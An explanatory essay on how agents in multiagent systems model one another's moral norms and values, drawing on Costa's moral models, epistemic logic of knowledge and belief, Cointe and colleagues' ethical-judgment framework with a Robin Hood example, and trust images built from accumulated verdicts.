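# How one agent learns another agent's moral values, and what limits it

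## What does it mean for one agent to know another's morality?

In computer science, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a delivery robot, a share-trading program or a person. A multiagent system is a group of agents that act in a shared environment and affect one another. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) recounts that computer scientists have studied such systems since the 1980s, building on earlier work in distributed systems, logic and game theory. Each agent controls only its own actions. A self-driving car, for example, sets its own speed and steering but has to anticipate the drivers around it.

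An agent has to anticipate what others would refuse to do on moral grounds and what they would hold against it. In principle, it could sometimes look this up. In the knowledge-based systems of the 1980s, engineers wrote facts and if-then rules into a store that they could inspect and correct line by line. Many newer agents run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model holds its knowledge implicitly, in the numerical weights of a neural network, so nobody can inspect it to find a particular rule. People's values can't be inspected directly either, so an agent mostly has to learn what others think right and wrong from what they do and say.

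### Norms and values

Researchers usually describe an agent's morality in terms of norms and values. A norm is a rule that prohibits, requires or permits a kind of conduct for a kind of agent. Sifakis contrasts norms with physical constraints. A concrete barrier stops a car, but a driver can run a red light even though it is forbidden. The norm still applies when it is broken, and the driver may face a sanction, which is a penalty such as a fine, blame or exclusion. A value is something an agent holds to be good, such as honesty or loyalty, which its actions can promote or harm. An agent's value system is the relative importance it gives to its values.

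Norms and values also call for different kinds of assessment. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, treat compliance with a norm as a yes-or-no matter and the promotion of a value as a matter of degree. They combine the two in a simple formula. Let s be the situation, a an action, v(s, a) the degree to which the action serves some value, and AR the set of situation-action pairs that the norms leave acceptable. The agent then chooses

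a = argmax v(s, a), subject to (s, a) ∈ AR

The agent takes the action that best serves the value among those its norms allow. The norms may well rule out the action that would have served the value best.

Suppose that agent B runs a medicine store and has one dose left, which agents C and D both ask for. C is sicker and is B's regular trading partner, while D is a stranger. B gives the dose to C while agent A, who may one day need medicine too, is watching. The gift complies with both the norm "serve the sickest first" and the norm "serve partners first", so A can't tell which one B holds. B may also have no such rule and may simply have weighed health against loyalty. Sileno and Zurek note that one can redescribe an agent that maximises a value as an agent obliged to pick whichever action scores highest, although the redescription loses information. A can seldom tell from a single act which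 description fits.

### Moral knowledge, moral truth and prediction

From here on, "moral knowledge" means what one agent knows about another agent's morality. Philosophers normally use the term for knowledge of right and wrong themselves. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Epistemology, Moral*, defines moral epistemology as the study of whether, how and what we know about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* likewise discusses moral justification as it bears on "putatively reliable representations of moral reality". In the sense used here, A can know that B puts partners first when handing out scarce medicine and still think B is wrong to do so. If B in fact puts the sick first, A is mistaken about B, whatever the right way to hand out the medicine may be. This sense leaves open whether there are moral truths at all.

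Knowing B's morality is different from being able to predict B's behaviour, though the two are hard to separate because behaviour is A's main evidence. If A has watched B serve C forty times, A can predict what B will do next time without any idea of B's reasons. A can also know B's norm and still predict wrongly, because agents break their own norms when other goals matter more to them.

An experiment on beliefs shows how wide such a gap can be. In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), language models played repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker gains a point by matching the opponent's choice, and the hider gains one by avoiding it. The strategic opponents were programmed with explicit rules for updating their beliefs about the other player, so the experimenters knew at each step what the opponent believed and how likely it was to make each choice.

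Training on recorded games improved the play of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in both roles, but did not give it an accurate picture of the opponent. On six recorded games, the trained model's estimates of the opponent's next move had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for a constant guess of one half. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs also did worse than a constant guess, at 0.016 against 0.011. When the experimenters gave the larger GPT-5.4 a correct belief, its choices matched the best available move in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%. Asking it to work out and report the belief itself did not reliably improve its forecasts.

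The samples in these diagnostic tests are small, and a belief about a hiding place is much simpler than a moral outlook. But the experimenters could check the models' answers against the opponent's actual beliefs, which A can rarely do with B. If models can play well even when their answers about the opponent's beliefs are inaccurate, then A's smooth dealings with B are weak evidence that A understands B's morals.

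### How agents model one another

Researchers studied how agents model other agents long before they took an interest in those agents' morals. The early work was in game theory, and because chess and similar games drove much of what followed, many researchers still speak of "opponent modelling" even when nobody is competing. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys the field and describes a model in general as a function. It takes some portion of the observed interaction history, such as what the modelled agent did in past situations, and predicts some property of that agent, such as its next action, its goals, its plans, or a class of behaviour like "aggressive".

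Learning another agent's actions means estimating P(aj | H), the probability that agent j takes action aj after a history of observations H = ⟨o1, o2, ..., ot⟩. The simplest method, called "fictitious play", dates from 1951. It counts how often the other agent has taken each action and uses those frequencies as the probabilities. More elaborate methods make the frequencies depend on circumstances. Others assume that the agent is maximising some unknown utility function, a numerical measure of what it prefers, and try to reconstruct that function from its choices.

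All of these methods rest on assumptions about the modelled agent, several of which matter for a moral case. The modeller may assume that the agent's behaviour is fixed or allow it to change, and may or may not know which factors enter into the agent's decisions. If A has never thought of partnership as something B might care about, A will look for B's reasons among other factors. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can become very unreliable when the modeller neither knows the relevant factors nor can recover them from the history. The modeller may also be unable to observe everything the agent acts on. In this respect a medicine store is closer to poker, where each player acts partly on cards the others cannot see, than to chess, where both players see everything, since B may know things about C's health that A does not.

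Type-based reasoning is a family of methods that seems well suited to A's problem. The modeller lists a few types the other agent might belong to and works out how likely each is, given the actions observed so far. The modeller can adapt quickly if the true type is on the list, but if it is missing, the predictions can be wrong and the modeller can't tell this from the probabilities. For example, if A considers only "sickest first" and "partners first", it will keep dividing its confidence between the two even if B drew lots and C happened to win.

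Albrecht and Stone's summary of the main methods lists their outputs as action probabilities, class labels, goals, plans and joint properties of groups, but not moral norms. Norms would fit the scheme, since a norm that B has adopted is a property of B like any other, but someone still has to specify what a model of another agent's morality should contain.

### Costa's claim

Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa made a proposal of this kind in *Moral Systems of Agent Societies* (2016). He wanted to help people analyse and design agent societies. He defines these as multiagent systems that agents can freely enter and leave, whose organisation outlasts any particular member, and which operate in a definite physical environment. He was especially concerned with societies of artificial agents placed among diverse human groups, sometimes as go-betweens. These agents will meet people whose moral views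 contradict one another, and Costa wanted designers to provide the architecture for handling this. He followed the legal theorist Hans Kelsen's approach to law, describing the structure and working of a moral system while leaving the content of its norms open.

Costa defines agent A's moral model of agent B as the set of moral features determined by what A knows of B's morality. He calls this knowledge relativistic because it depends on who A is, who B is, and A's means of gathering information about B. He supports the point with a logic in which each agent can distinguish only some of the states its society might be in. He also argues that moral models are observational, so A can acquire the knowledge only piece by piece, and the model is always tentative because it reflects only what A has gathered so far. In his view, the model is also always incomplete, with too little detail to distinguish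 B from other agents with a similar morality. Costa concludes from this that moral judgments of individuals are really judgments of types.

These links are not equally strong. It is hard to deny that a picture built from observations stays open to revision. But building it piece by piece doesn't mean it must always be incomplete, just as a jigsaw puzzle can be finished. Costa needs the further premise that there is always more to B's morality than A has been able to observe. His paper offers definitions without experiments, and he asserts this premise more than he argues for it.

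In 2019 Costa and Helder Coelho published a model of the social mechanisms through which morality regulates exchanges between agents. The same year, Costa formalised an account by the psychologist Jean Piaget, in which the morality of an exchange depends on the kind of respect the parties have for each other, and in particular on whether they regard each other as equals. This account focuses on the relation between two agents, so it would suit B and C, whose long partnership may carry obligations of its own. The 2016 definitions are still the place to start for understanding what one agent can know of another's morality.

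### What a moral model contains

Costa builds moral knowledge out of four kinds of proposition.

- **Moral norms** have the form prohib(Ag, Cnd), oblig(Ag, Cnd) or permit(Ag, Cnd). They prohibit, oblige or permit agents of the class Ag to perform conducts of the class Cnd. A conduct is a behaviour of an agent or group, or its part in an interaction.
- **Moral facts** state that a particular agent performs a particular conduct at a time t, which may lie in the past, the present or the future.
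- **Moral judgments** state that an agent, at some time, assigns praise or blame to a moral fact.
- **Moral judgment rules** connect the other three. If an agent's conduct complies with a given norm, another agent is allowed to praise it for that conduct. If the conduct does not comply, another agent is allowed to blame it.

Praise and blame are the only verdicts, so an agent cannot find a conduct excusable, slightly wrong, or better than the alternative. The rules also allow a verdict without requiring one, so B's silence about another storekeeper's conduct need not mean approval. Making a judgment is itself a conduct, so agents can blame one another for blaming. Costa does not formally define what it is for a conduct to comply with a norm, though this notion is important.

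A moral model has five parts, which Costa writes as MMdl = (RAgs, MNrms, MJRls, MFcts, MJdgms). Suppose A has seen B hand the dose to C and heard C praise B for it. A's model might look like this.

| Part | What it holds | A's entries |
|---|---|---|
| RAgs | The agents and groups the model refers to | B, C and D |
| MNrms | The moral norms valid in the model; at its core, those A believes B has adopted | "Storekeepers must serve the sickest first", or "storekeepers must serve partners first"? |
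| MJRls | The judgment rules these agents have adopted | "One may praise a storekeeper who complies with the norm and blame one who does not" (A's guess) |
| MFcts | Moral facts about these agents | B gave the last dose to C at time 1; C praised B for it at time 2 |
| MJdgms | Judgments by these agents | C praised B for it at time 2 |

C's praise appears twice because Costa requires every judgment to also count as a moral fact, so that agents can judge it too. The praise does not help A much, because C benefits under either norm and would presumably be pleased either way.

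A cares about the row for norms but has no good way to fill it in. The two candidates do not conflict in Costa's sense, which would require one rule to forbid what the other permits or obliges, because both oblige B to serve C. A can enter one norm, enter both or leave the row empty, but the sets do not include degrees of confidence, so A cannot record that it thinks "sickest first" twice as likely as "partners first". This is an awkward gap because the theory treats all such knowledge as tentative. The five parts also do not include a value system. Costa says at the outset that moral systems embody values as well as norms, yet if B was weighing health against loyalty, A has nowhere to record the weights.

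Costa describes one way a moral model grows. When A judges B's conduct, A adds B to the reference set if B was not already there, along with the fact that B performed the conduct and A's own verdict. A must already have the judgment rule that it applies. So if A praises B for serving the sickest, A's model gains a record of that praise, but the row for B's norms does not change. Costa specifies what a moral model holds but gives no procedure for inferring the norm B had in mind from the dose B handed over.

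## Why does the knowledge depend on who is modelling whom?

Two agents can watch the same storekeeper and learn different things about its morals. One may have seen more than the other. Costa thinks that what one agent can know about another also depends on who decides which possibilities count and on what the first agent believes. He makes this point using a logic that computer scientists first developed for networks of machines.

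### Knowledge as what holds in every remaining possibility

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) studied distributed systems, in which several computers work together by sending messages. No computer sees the whole system, so each can act only on its starting information and the events it has observed since. Engineers explain these systems in terms of knowledge. For example, they say that a sender may discard a data packet once it "knows" the packet has arrived. Halpern and Moses wanted to define knowledge precisely in this setting.

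They start from everything that could happen. A run is one complete history of the system, and a point is a run together with a time, so a point fixes the state of the whole system at one moment. At each point every agent has a view, which can depend only on what that agent has observed so far. Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if its view is the same at both. Writing Ki φ for "agent i knows φ", the definition is:

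Ki φ is true at (r, t) if and only if φ is true at every point (r′, t′) where agent i has the same view as at (r, t)

An agent knows whatever holds in every state it can't rule out. This idea comes from the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. *Beyond knowing that* (Wang, 2016) summarizes his notion of knowledge as the elimination of uncertainty. An agent can never rule out the state it is actually in, so whatever it knows is true, though what it believes may be false.

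Under this definition, an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, and whenever it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. Halpern and Moses point out that the agent need not be aware of any of this or have computed it. If B's norm follows from A's observations by an argument that would take A a century to find, A already knows the norm in this sense. The definition is useful for establishing limits because it depends only on the information A has, not on what A can work out from it. If A's complete history leaves B's norm open, A cannot determine the norm by any amount of reasoning until it observes something more.

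The analyst also has to choose what goes into a view. If the view holds the agent's complete history, the agent never forgets. If it holds only the agent's present internal state, the agent cannot distinguish between different pasts that lead to the same state.

### Two watchers at the medicine store

Costa applies this logic to agent societies. A global state is a pair s = (γ, t), where γ is a configuration of the society and t is a time. An idealised external observer, O, sees every detail. O decides which states there are and supplies a function vO(s, p), which returns "true" or "false" for each state s and each basic proposition p. Each agent groups together the states it can't tell apart.

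In the medicine store, A saw B give the last dose to C, who was both the sicker customer and B's trading partner. Agent E saw this too, but E had also been there earlier, when B served a sick stranger before a healthy partner. A knows E was there that earlier time but doesn't know what happened. Suppose O recognises three possible states, and B always acts as described in each of them.

| State | How B decides | Whom B served first on the earlier visit | Can A rule it out? | Can E rule it out? |
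|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By the norm "serve the sickest first" | The sick stranger | No | No |
| 2 | By the norm "serve partners first" | The healthy partner | No | Yes |
| 3 | By no norm; B weighs health against loyalty and gives health more weight | The sick stranger | No | No |

C gets the last dose in all three states, so A can't tell them apart from what it saw. A can claim to know that B gave C the dose and that B decides in one of these three ways. E can rule out state 2 and can also claim to know that B does not follow "partners first". But E can't claim to know that B follows "sickest first", because B might be weighing health against loyalty. If E lost its record of the earlier visit, and its view held only what it now remembers, it would know no more about B's norm than A does.

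Two agents can also know something together that neither knows alone. Suppose B is a program, and its engineer F knows that B runs on a fixed norm but not which one. F can rule out state 3, and E can rule out state 2. If state 1 is actual, anyone who combined their information would know that B follows "sickest first". Halpern and Moses call this distributed knowledge. A society could have a good deal of distributed knowledge about a member's morals that no single agent could state.

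These results depend on O's list of states. If O had left out state 3, E would know that B follows "sickest first". If O had added a fourth state, in which B holds "partners first" but broke it on the earlier visit, E would no longer know even that B rejects that norm. E has seen the same things in each case. Costa calls this dependence external relativity. O's description is objective in that it comes from outside and O takes it to be complete, but it is still O's. Saying that E knows B's norm therefore means little without saying which alternatives O listed.

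The table also depends on what counts as complying with a norm. E could exclude state 2 because a storekeeper who follows "partners first" would have served the healthy partner first. But if the norm covers only partners in urgent need, serving the sick stranger would comply with it, and E could no longer exclude state 2. Costa leaves compliance formally undefined, so his logic can't determine which reading is right. A modeller can learn about B's norms from B's conduct only once someone has specified what each norm would require B to do.

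A further problem with Costa's account of indistinguishability is that, taken literally, it is circular. He says that an agent can't distinguish two states when its knowledge about the society is the same in both, but he defines knowledge in terms of the states the agent can't distinguish. Halpern and Moses avoid the circle by defining views in terms of what the agent has observed. Costa's account works if we read it the same way.

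### When agents differ over what is true

So far A and E have differed only in what they saw. Costa's main change to the logic gives each agent its own truth function, vA for A and vE for E, alongside O's. A now "relativistically" knows p if p is true by A's own function in every state that A can't tell apart from the present one. Costa still takes the set of states from O, so that the different truth functions at least apply to the same things. He calls the result internal relativity.

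Suppose A and E both watch B serve a customer in severe pain before one who feels fairly well but has a dangerous infection. A and E both know all the medical facts, but A judges who is sicker by their pain, while E judges by the danger to their life. "B served the sicker customer first" is then true for A and false for E in the same state. Another visit to the store might have ended A's earlier ignorance, but here A and E could watch B all year and still disagree.

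*Epistemic Relativism in Agent Societies* (Costa, 2011) had proposed a semantic model of this kind of relativism several years earlier. It starts from the view that societies construct their knowledge under particular historical conditions, so what one society has established may differ from what another has. However, separate truth functions don't show why two agents differ. The agents may mean different things by a word, or one may be mistaken.

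Halpern and Kets (2014) work out the first possibility in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity*. Their logic also gives each agent its own function for assigning truth values, but they treat the differences as differences of interpretation. They show that one common function is enough if the language has a separate proposition for each agent's reading. "B served the sicker customer first" becomes two propositions, one in A's sense of "sicker" and one in E's. The first is true and the second false, and nobody has to disagree about either. Halpern and Kets still find it useful to model ambiguity directly, but their translation helps a moral modeller by making what B means by "sickest" an ordinary fact about B, which A can try to find out and can be right or wrong about.

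### When may A say that B knows something?

A modeller has to keep track of what others know as well as what they do. If B served C first without knowing that D was sicker, A will want to record that. Costa's Rule of Internal Assignment sets out when A may credit B with knowing p in a state s. A may do so if and only if A can verify two things:

1. B knows p in s, as determined from O's point of view.
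2. A itself relativistically knows p in s.

The first condition requires A to verify something from a position that A doesn't occupy. Aucher (2010), in *An Internal Version of Epistemic Logic*, shows how much this matters with the example of a coin in a closed box. Yann and Alice are in the room, and Alice secretly opens the box and looks. An outside observer who knows everything will model Alice as knowing which side is up, while Yann, who suspects nothing, will model her as not knowing. A is in Yann's position with respect to B. Aucher shows that one can derive each agent's model from the observer's, but can't recover the observer's model from a single agent's, because that takes the models of all the agents plus the facts about the world.

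Costa includes the condition because it gives an objective point of comparison when different agents credit B with different knowledge. A designer who is analysing a simulated society and has access to every state can use it this way, but an agent living in the society can't use it as a test.

One could repair the condition by requiring only that B know p in every state that A can't rule out. In Halpern and Moses's notation this is KA KB p, "A knows that B knows p", and it depends only on A's information. But whatever B knows is true, so if A knows that B knows p, A also knows p. For example, nobody can consistently say "B knows that the store is empty, but I don't know whether it is". With a single truth function, the repaired first condition would therefore imply the second, which makes the second seem less arbitrary than it first appears.

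Costa's rule is a problem because A often needs to credit B with knowledge that A lacks. If state 1 of the table is the actual one, B follows "sickest first". We assume that B knows this is its norm, but neither A nor E does. Under Costa's rule, neither of them may then credit B with knowing it. This situation is normal in moral modelling, because the modelled agent usually has better information about its own rules than the modeller has.

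Wang's work suggests a way out, because an agent can also know whether something is so or know what something is. An agent knows whether p if it knows that p or knows that not-p. It knows what the value of c is if c has the same value in every state the agent can't rule out. Let c be B's way of deciding. B can tell the three states apart, so B knows what c is in each of them. These are all the states A has left, so A knows that B knows what c is, even though A still has three candidates for it. A also knows that E knows whether B follows "partners first", because E would have learned this from the earlier visit whatever B did, and this gives A a reason to ask E. Costa's rule covers only knowing that p, so it gives A no way to record these facts about what B and E know.

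The rule has a second gap, which Wang's operators don't fill. It ignores B's own truth function, because the first condition uses O's and the second uses A's. This is odd in a theory designed to let agents have their own truths. Suppose B takes it to be true that storekeepers must serve partners first, and A takes it to be false. A can't credit B with knowing this norm, since A would have to accept it first. Yet a moral model should record norms that B accepts and A rejects.

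### Would belief or probability serve better?

Using belief instead of knowledge would solve that last problem, because A can write that B believes storekeepers must serve partners first without agreeing with B. Costa's moral models already rely on this weaker notion, since they record the norms that A believes B has adopted. Halpern and Moses also describe a more general structure in which each agent has a set of beliefs that depends only on its history and may include falsehoods.

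Belief also suits A's position as a member of the society. Aucher notes that when the modeller is one of the agents, its beliefs and its knowledge coincide. If A believes that B puts the sickest first, A regards this as true and can't check it from outside its own view. But in Aucher's logic, A need not assume that anyone else believes it.

A false belief can even survive indefinitely. In a town where the sickest customer is always one of B's partners, B could follow "partners first" while A believes that B follows "sickest first", and nothing A could see there would prove the belief wrong. Halpern and Moses call such a set of beliefs internally knowledge consistent. Roughly, this means that every history an agent could have is also one it could have had in a narrower system in which all the beliefs were true. A can safely act on the false belief as long as A deals with B only in that town,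 but it would mislead A if B opened a store somewhere else.

Plain belief doesn't show how unsure a modeller is. Halpern and Kets's logic includes the probability that each agent gives to a statement, and treats belief as probability one. If A and E both began by giving each of the three states a probability of one third, A would still do so, while E would now give one half to state 1, one half to state 3 and zero to state 2. These probabilities give more information than the fact that neither agent knows B's norm, and they supply the degrees of confidence missing from Costa's moral model. A can then revise them as it sees more. *Coordination through ambiguous language* (2022) also combines probabilities with interpretations that vary between agents, and makes meaning relative to the player throughout. Probabilities don't remove external relativity, though, because they also cover only the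 states on the list.

Belief with degrees of probability is therefore better than knowledge for A's record of B. Knowledge in Halpern and Moses's sense is still useful to an analyst who wants to establish what A could find out. Neither provides the learning procedure missing from Costa's theory, which takes as given the states that A can't tell apart.

### How two private truths become a contradiction

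A and E can differ without contradicting each other as long as "true for A" and "true for E" remain separate. According to Costa, the contradiction arises when an agent puts itself in O's place and treats what is true for it as objectively true. He calls this step externalisation.

In the case of the customer in pain and the customer with the infection, A relativistically knows p, that B served the sicker one first, and then claims that p is objectively true. E relativistically knows not-p and claims that not-p is objectively true. These claims contradict each other about the same state, and each agent concludes that the other is objectively wrong. O assigns p a single truth value, so from O's point of view at least one of them must be mistaken. Human groups can also claim that their own moral views are objectively true, and Costa's go-between agents would then face such contradictions.

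A may then praise B while E blames it, although both hold that storekeepers must serve the sickest first. Costa defines a moral contradiction as a clash between judgments that rests on a conflict between norms. This definition doesn't quite cover the case, because A and E share a norm and disagree about whether B followed it. An account of compliance would help here too.

*Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) gives an example with only one state, in which a proposition p is true under player 1's interpretation and false under player 2's. If each player assumes everyone interprets p as it does, then according to player 1, p is a matter of common belief, meaning that everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. According to player 2, not-p is a matter of common belief. If each player instead understands how the other interprets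 p, it becomes common belief that player 1 believes p and player 2 believes not-p, so they agree to disagree. The two cases differ only in whether each player reads the other's beliefs through its own interpretation or through the other's.

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that agents who start from the same probabilities can't have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to the same event. Halpern and Kets show that such agents can disagree openly if they interpret statements differently, but only within limits. Suppose all the states are connected through the agents' uncertainty, and the states where A and E interpret a statement differently have a total initial probability of at most ε. Then the probabilities they are commonly believed to give that statement can differ by at most ε. If A and E would differ over who is sicker in only 5% of cases, an open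 gap of 30 percentage points between their probabilities must have some other source, such as different starting assumptions.

Agents may find it hard to make their differences common knowledge. Halpern and Moses proved that agents can't create common knowledge by sending messages that might get lost. They illustrate this with two generals who will attack only if each is sure that the other will too. The first sends a messenger, the second has to confirm that he arrived, the first has to confirm the confirmation, and no number of messages is enough. A and E could tell each other what they mean by "sicker" and still not have common knowledge of the difference. A few rounds would probably be enough for most purposes, since each would at least stop assuming that the other means the same thing.

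Explaining one's terms won't remove every contradiction. Suppose A holds that storekeepers must serve partners first, E holds that they must not, and both use the words in the same sense. Each can record the other's norm accurately and still blame what the other praises. If they externalise their views, Costa's logic implies that at least one of them is mistaken, because O is supposed to assign a truth value to every proposition, and Costa counts norms as propositions. O can determine which norm each of them has adopted, but Costa gives no reason to think that O could also determine which norm is right.

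## How does a judge's information about another agent change its verdict?

To praise or blame another agent, a judge needs beliefs about the situation and moral standards. It can use its own, those of the agent it is judging, or a mixture. *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2016) models this choice. It describes how a judge reaches a verdict and which parts of the judge's reasoning change as it learns more about the other agent, whereas Costa's moral models, from the same year, record verdicts of praise and blame.

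### From beliefs and desires to a rightful action

An agent in this model uses the same four-step procedure to choose its own actions and to judge those of others.

1. The agent observes the world and updates its beliefs and desires.
2. It works out which actions are possible and which are desirable. An action is possible if the agent believes that the conditions for it hold. It is desirable if the agent wants to do it or wants one of its consequences.
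3. It works out which actions are moral, using its values and moral rules.
4. It works out which actions are rightful, by applying ethical principles to the results of steps 2 and 3.

Step 3 uses what philosophers call a theory of the good, which has two parts in the model. "Value supports" specify what counts as serving a value in given circumstances. For example, giving something to an agent one believes to be poor supports generosity. Moral rules attach a label such as "moral" or "immoral" to an action or a value. An action can be moral even if the agent can't do it and doesn't want to.

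Step 4 uses a theory of the right, which consists of ethical principles and a ranking of them. An agent needs one because what is good, what it wants and what it can do often differ. Cointe and colleagues give the example of a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. Stealing is bad according to the theory of the good, so an agent needs a theory of the right to conclude, as some philosophers do, that the orphan may take the apple.

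They illustrate the ranking with an old puzzle. A man is hiding in a householder's home, and his would-be killer comes to the door and asks where he is. The householder's moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and the householder also wants no trouble with the killer. There are three principles, with the highest-ranked first:

- Satisfy the doctrine of double effect, which allows an act with a bad side effect only under certain conditions. One of these is that the bad effect must not be the means to the good one.
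- Avoid anything that a moral rule forbids.
- Do anything possible that a moral rule or a desire speaks for.

In their analysis, lying fails the first principle. Telling the truth and refusing to answer both pass it, but telling the truth gives the man away and fails the second principle, so the householder should refuse to answer. If the householder had the same theory of the good but only the first principle, telling the truth and refusing to answer would be tied.

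### Little John's gift

Cointe and colleagues tested the model with a small program about Robin Hood. They wrote it in Answer Set Programming, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer finds what follows from them. Robin Hood believes that Paul is poor and Peter is rich. He wants to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich, and one of his moral rules is that being generous to the poor is moral. Under his highest-ranked principle, he should choose an action that is possible, desirable and moral. Under the next, he should choose one that is possible, moral and not undesirable.

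None of Robin Hood's options satisfies the highest principle, because he has no particular desire to give Paul money and the things he does want to do are not moral by his rules. Giving to Paul is the only option that satisfies the second principle, so it is his only rightful action.

Little John then gives money to Peter. Robin Hood first judges him blind, knowing nothing about him except this action. The program checks whether giving to Peter is on Robin Hood's own list of rightful actions. It isn't, so the verdict is "unethical".

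The experimenters then changed only Robin Hood's beliefs about Peter and Paul, replacing them with those of Little John, who thinks that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. Robin Hood's rule about generosity now applies to Peter, so giving to Peter becomes rightful and the verdict changes to "ethical". Little John's deed, Robin Hood's values and the way Robin Hood ranks his principles all stayed the same.

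Such information can also make a verdict harsher. Suppose Little John had given the money to Paul. A blind Robin Hood would approve, because he would have done the same. But Little John believed that Paul was rich and that a poor man would go without, so a Robin Hood who knew his beliefs would call the gift unethical. In both cases, the informed Robin Hood has to reason from beliefs he thinks are false. Costa's rule would not allow this, because it lets a modeller credit another agent with knowing something only if the modeller knows it too.

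The blind verdict is also crude, because "unethical" means only that the act was not among the ones Robin Hood would have found rightful. The program would have given the same verdict if Little John had stood still all day, or if he had robbed Prince John, which Robin Hood himself wants to do. Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no degrees of rightfulness. Like Costa's moral models, it has no degrees of certainty either, so if Robin Hood thinks it 70% likely that Little John believes Peter is poor, he can't conclude that the gift was probably ethical.

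Neither verdict depends on whether Peter is actually poor. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) describes a framework that keeps an agent's beliefs separate from the actual state of its environment. The agent uses its beliefs to decide what to do, while the environment determines what it can carry out. Robin Hood's program has no such record of the facts, so it can't determine which of the two men is wrong about Peter. It also doesn't take into account how Little John formed his belief. Many people would excuse an honest mistake but blame someone who could easily have checked. To make that distinction, a judge would need to know what Little John could have found out as well as what he believed.

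### What the judge fills in from its own morality

A judge can use more than the beliefs of the agent it is judging. Cointe and colleagues distinguish blind judgment, three forms of partially informed judgment and fully informed judgment. The judge uses its own equivalent of anything it doesn't know about the other agent.

| Kind of judgment | What the judge takes from the other agent | What the judge fills in from itself |
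|---|---|---|
| Blind | Only the deed | Beliefs, desires, theory of the good, theory of the right |
| Partially informed: situation | Beliefs, desires and available actions | Theory of the good, theory of the right |
| Partially informed: theory of the good | Values, moral rules and available actions | Theory of the right, and the situation unless the two share it |
| Partially informed: theory of the right | Ethical principles and their ranking | Theory of the good and the situation, unless the two share one of them |
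| Fully informed | All of these | Nothing |

A judge that knows another agent's theory of the good can judge that agent by the agent's own moral rules. This is useful when the agent has duties that the judge doesn't have, as when someone who is not a doctor judges whether a doctor has kept to the medical code. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018), the report of a French research project that developed the model further, adds a Friar Tuck who considers all stealing immoral, whereas Robin Hood objects only to stealing from the poor. If the friar robbed a rich man, Robin Hood would judge the theft immoral by the friar's rules but not by his own.

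Knowing another agent's theory of the right matters when two agents agree about what is good but differ over how much it should weigh against what they want. Suppose Little John robs Prince John and leaves Paul with nothing. Robin Hood ranks moral acts above acts that are merely desirable and not immoral, so he judges the robbery unethical. If Little John ranks those two principles the other way round, the robbery is rightful under his ranking, even when Robin Hood applies it with his own beliefs, desires and moral rules. Robin Hood can also use Little John's ranking to predict how Little John will judge him.

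A fully informed judge has replaced every part of its own reasoning with the other agent's, so its own values no longer affect the verdict. It can check whether Little John did what Little John's own morality recommends, but a ruthless agent that acts consistently on ruthless principles would also pass. Blind judgment checks whether the judge itself would have considered the act rightful in the situation as it sees it, so a fully informed verdict isn't simply a more accurate version of a blind one. Boissier and colleagues ask whether Little John should call an agent ethical merely for following its own ethics strictly, and they leave the question open. A judge that wants both verdicts has to run the procedure twice and compare the results, as Cointe and colleagues suggest Robin Hood do.

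For most purposes, the situation-aware form seems closest to what people mean by a fair judgment. The judge allows for what the other agent believed, wanted and could do, but keeps its own view of right and wrong.

### From single verdicts to trust

Agents often judge one another to decide whom to work with. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out that even a fully ethical agent would have to work with others that may have different ethical preferences or not consider ethics at all. One verdict is a poor basis for this decision, so Boissier and colleagues had agents combine many verdicts into an "image" of each agent they judged. They took from Costa the idea that an agent can store moral judgments as beliefs and reason with them. They call the result ethics-based cooperation.

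The judge checks each action it observes against its own beliefs, moral rules and principles. It can also use another agent's rules or principles if it has a record of them. The image is then a weighted share:

image = total weight of the conforming actions ÷ total weight of all the actions judged

The judge sorts this number into categories. In the project's simulation, an image below 0.4 was "improper", one from 0.4 up to 0.6 was "neutral" and anything higher was "congruent". Elsewhere the report gives 0.75 as an example lower limit for "congruent". The judge trusts an agent whose image reaches a category the judge chose in advance.

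Suppose A watches B serve ten customers and sees B break A's rules three times, all among the first five. With equal weights, B's image is 0.7, below the 0.75 needed to pass. If A counts each of the last five customers twice, the image rises to 12/15, or 0.8, and B passes. For Boissier and colleagues, giving recent acts more weight is a form of forgiveness, and tolerance means applying a low moral standard until the judge has seen enough. As in Costa's theory, agents can also have moral rules about judging, such as a rule against building trust without tolerance and forgiveness.

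An agent has only one ethical image of another agent, B, but it can have several moral images of B, each based on a different set of rules. For example, it might trust B to be honest but not to be careful. It can then use this trust in further moral rules, such as one that forbids dishonesty towards agents it trusts to be honest.

Averaging many verdicts helps if the judge's errors are random, but blind judgment can produce the same error every time. If Little John gives to Peter every week and Robin Hood judges each gift blind, Little John's image will stay at zero no matter how long Robin Hood watches. If Robin Hood learned that Little John believes Peter is poor, the same gifts would give an image of one. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the image doesn't show why a judge found an act unethical. The reason may be that the two agents differ in their theory of the good, their theory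 of the right or their assessment of the situation.

A good image can also mislead. In the simulation, agents traded shares on an artificial market. One group chose their trades by an ethical procedure, with values such as protecting the environment, and its three subgroups had different theories of the good. A second group placed random orders to imitate the noise of a real market. An ethical agent then judged the others by their completed trades. Agents with the same ethics as the judge kept a similar image throughout, as the researchers had expected, and most of the others drifted slowly towards a stable value. But traders who had to deal in particular assets stayed at exactly 0 if they had no opportunity to act morally by the judge's standards, or exactly 1 if they had no opportunity to act immorally. A trader with no values could therefore get a perfect image by placing random orders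 for a share that the judge approved of. The researchers note that their model assesses only whether behaviour conforms to an ethics, not the intentions behind it.

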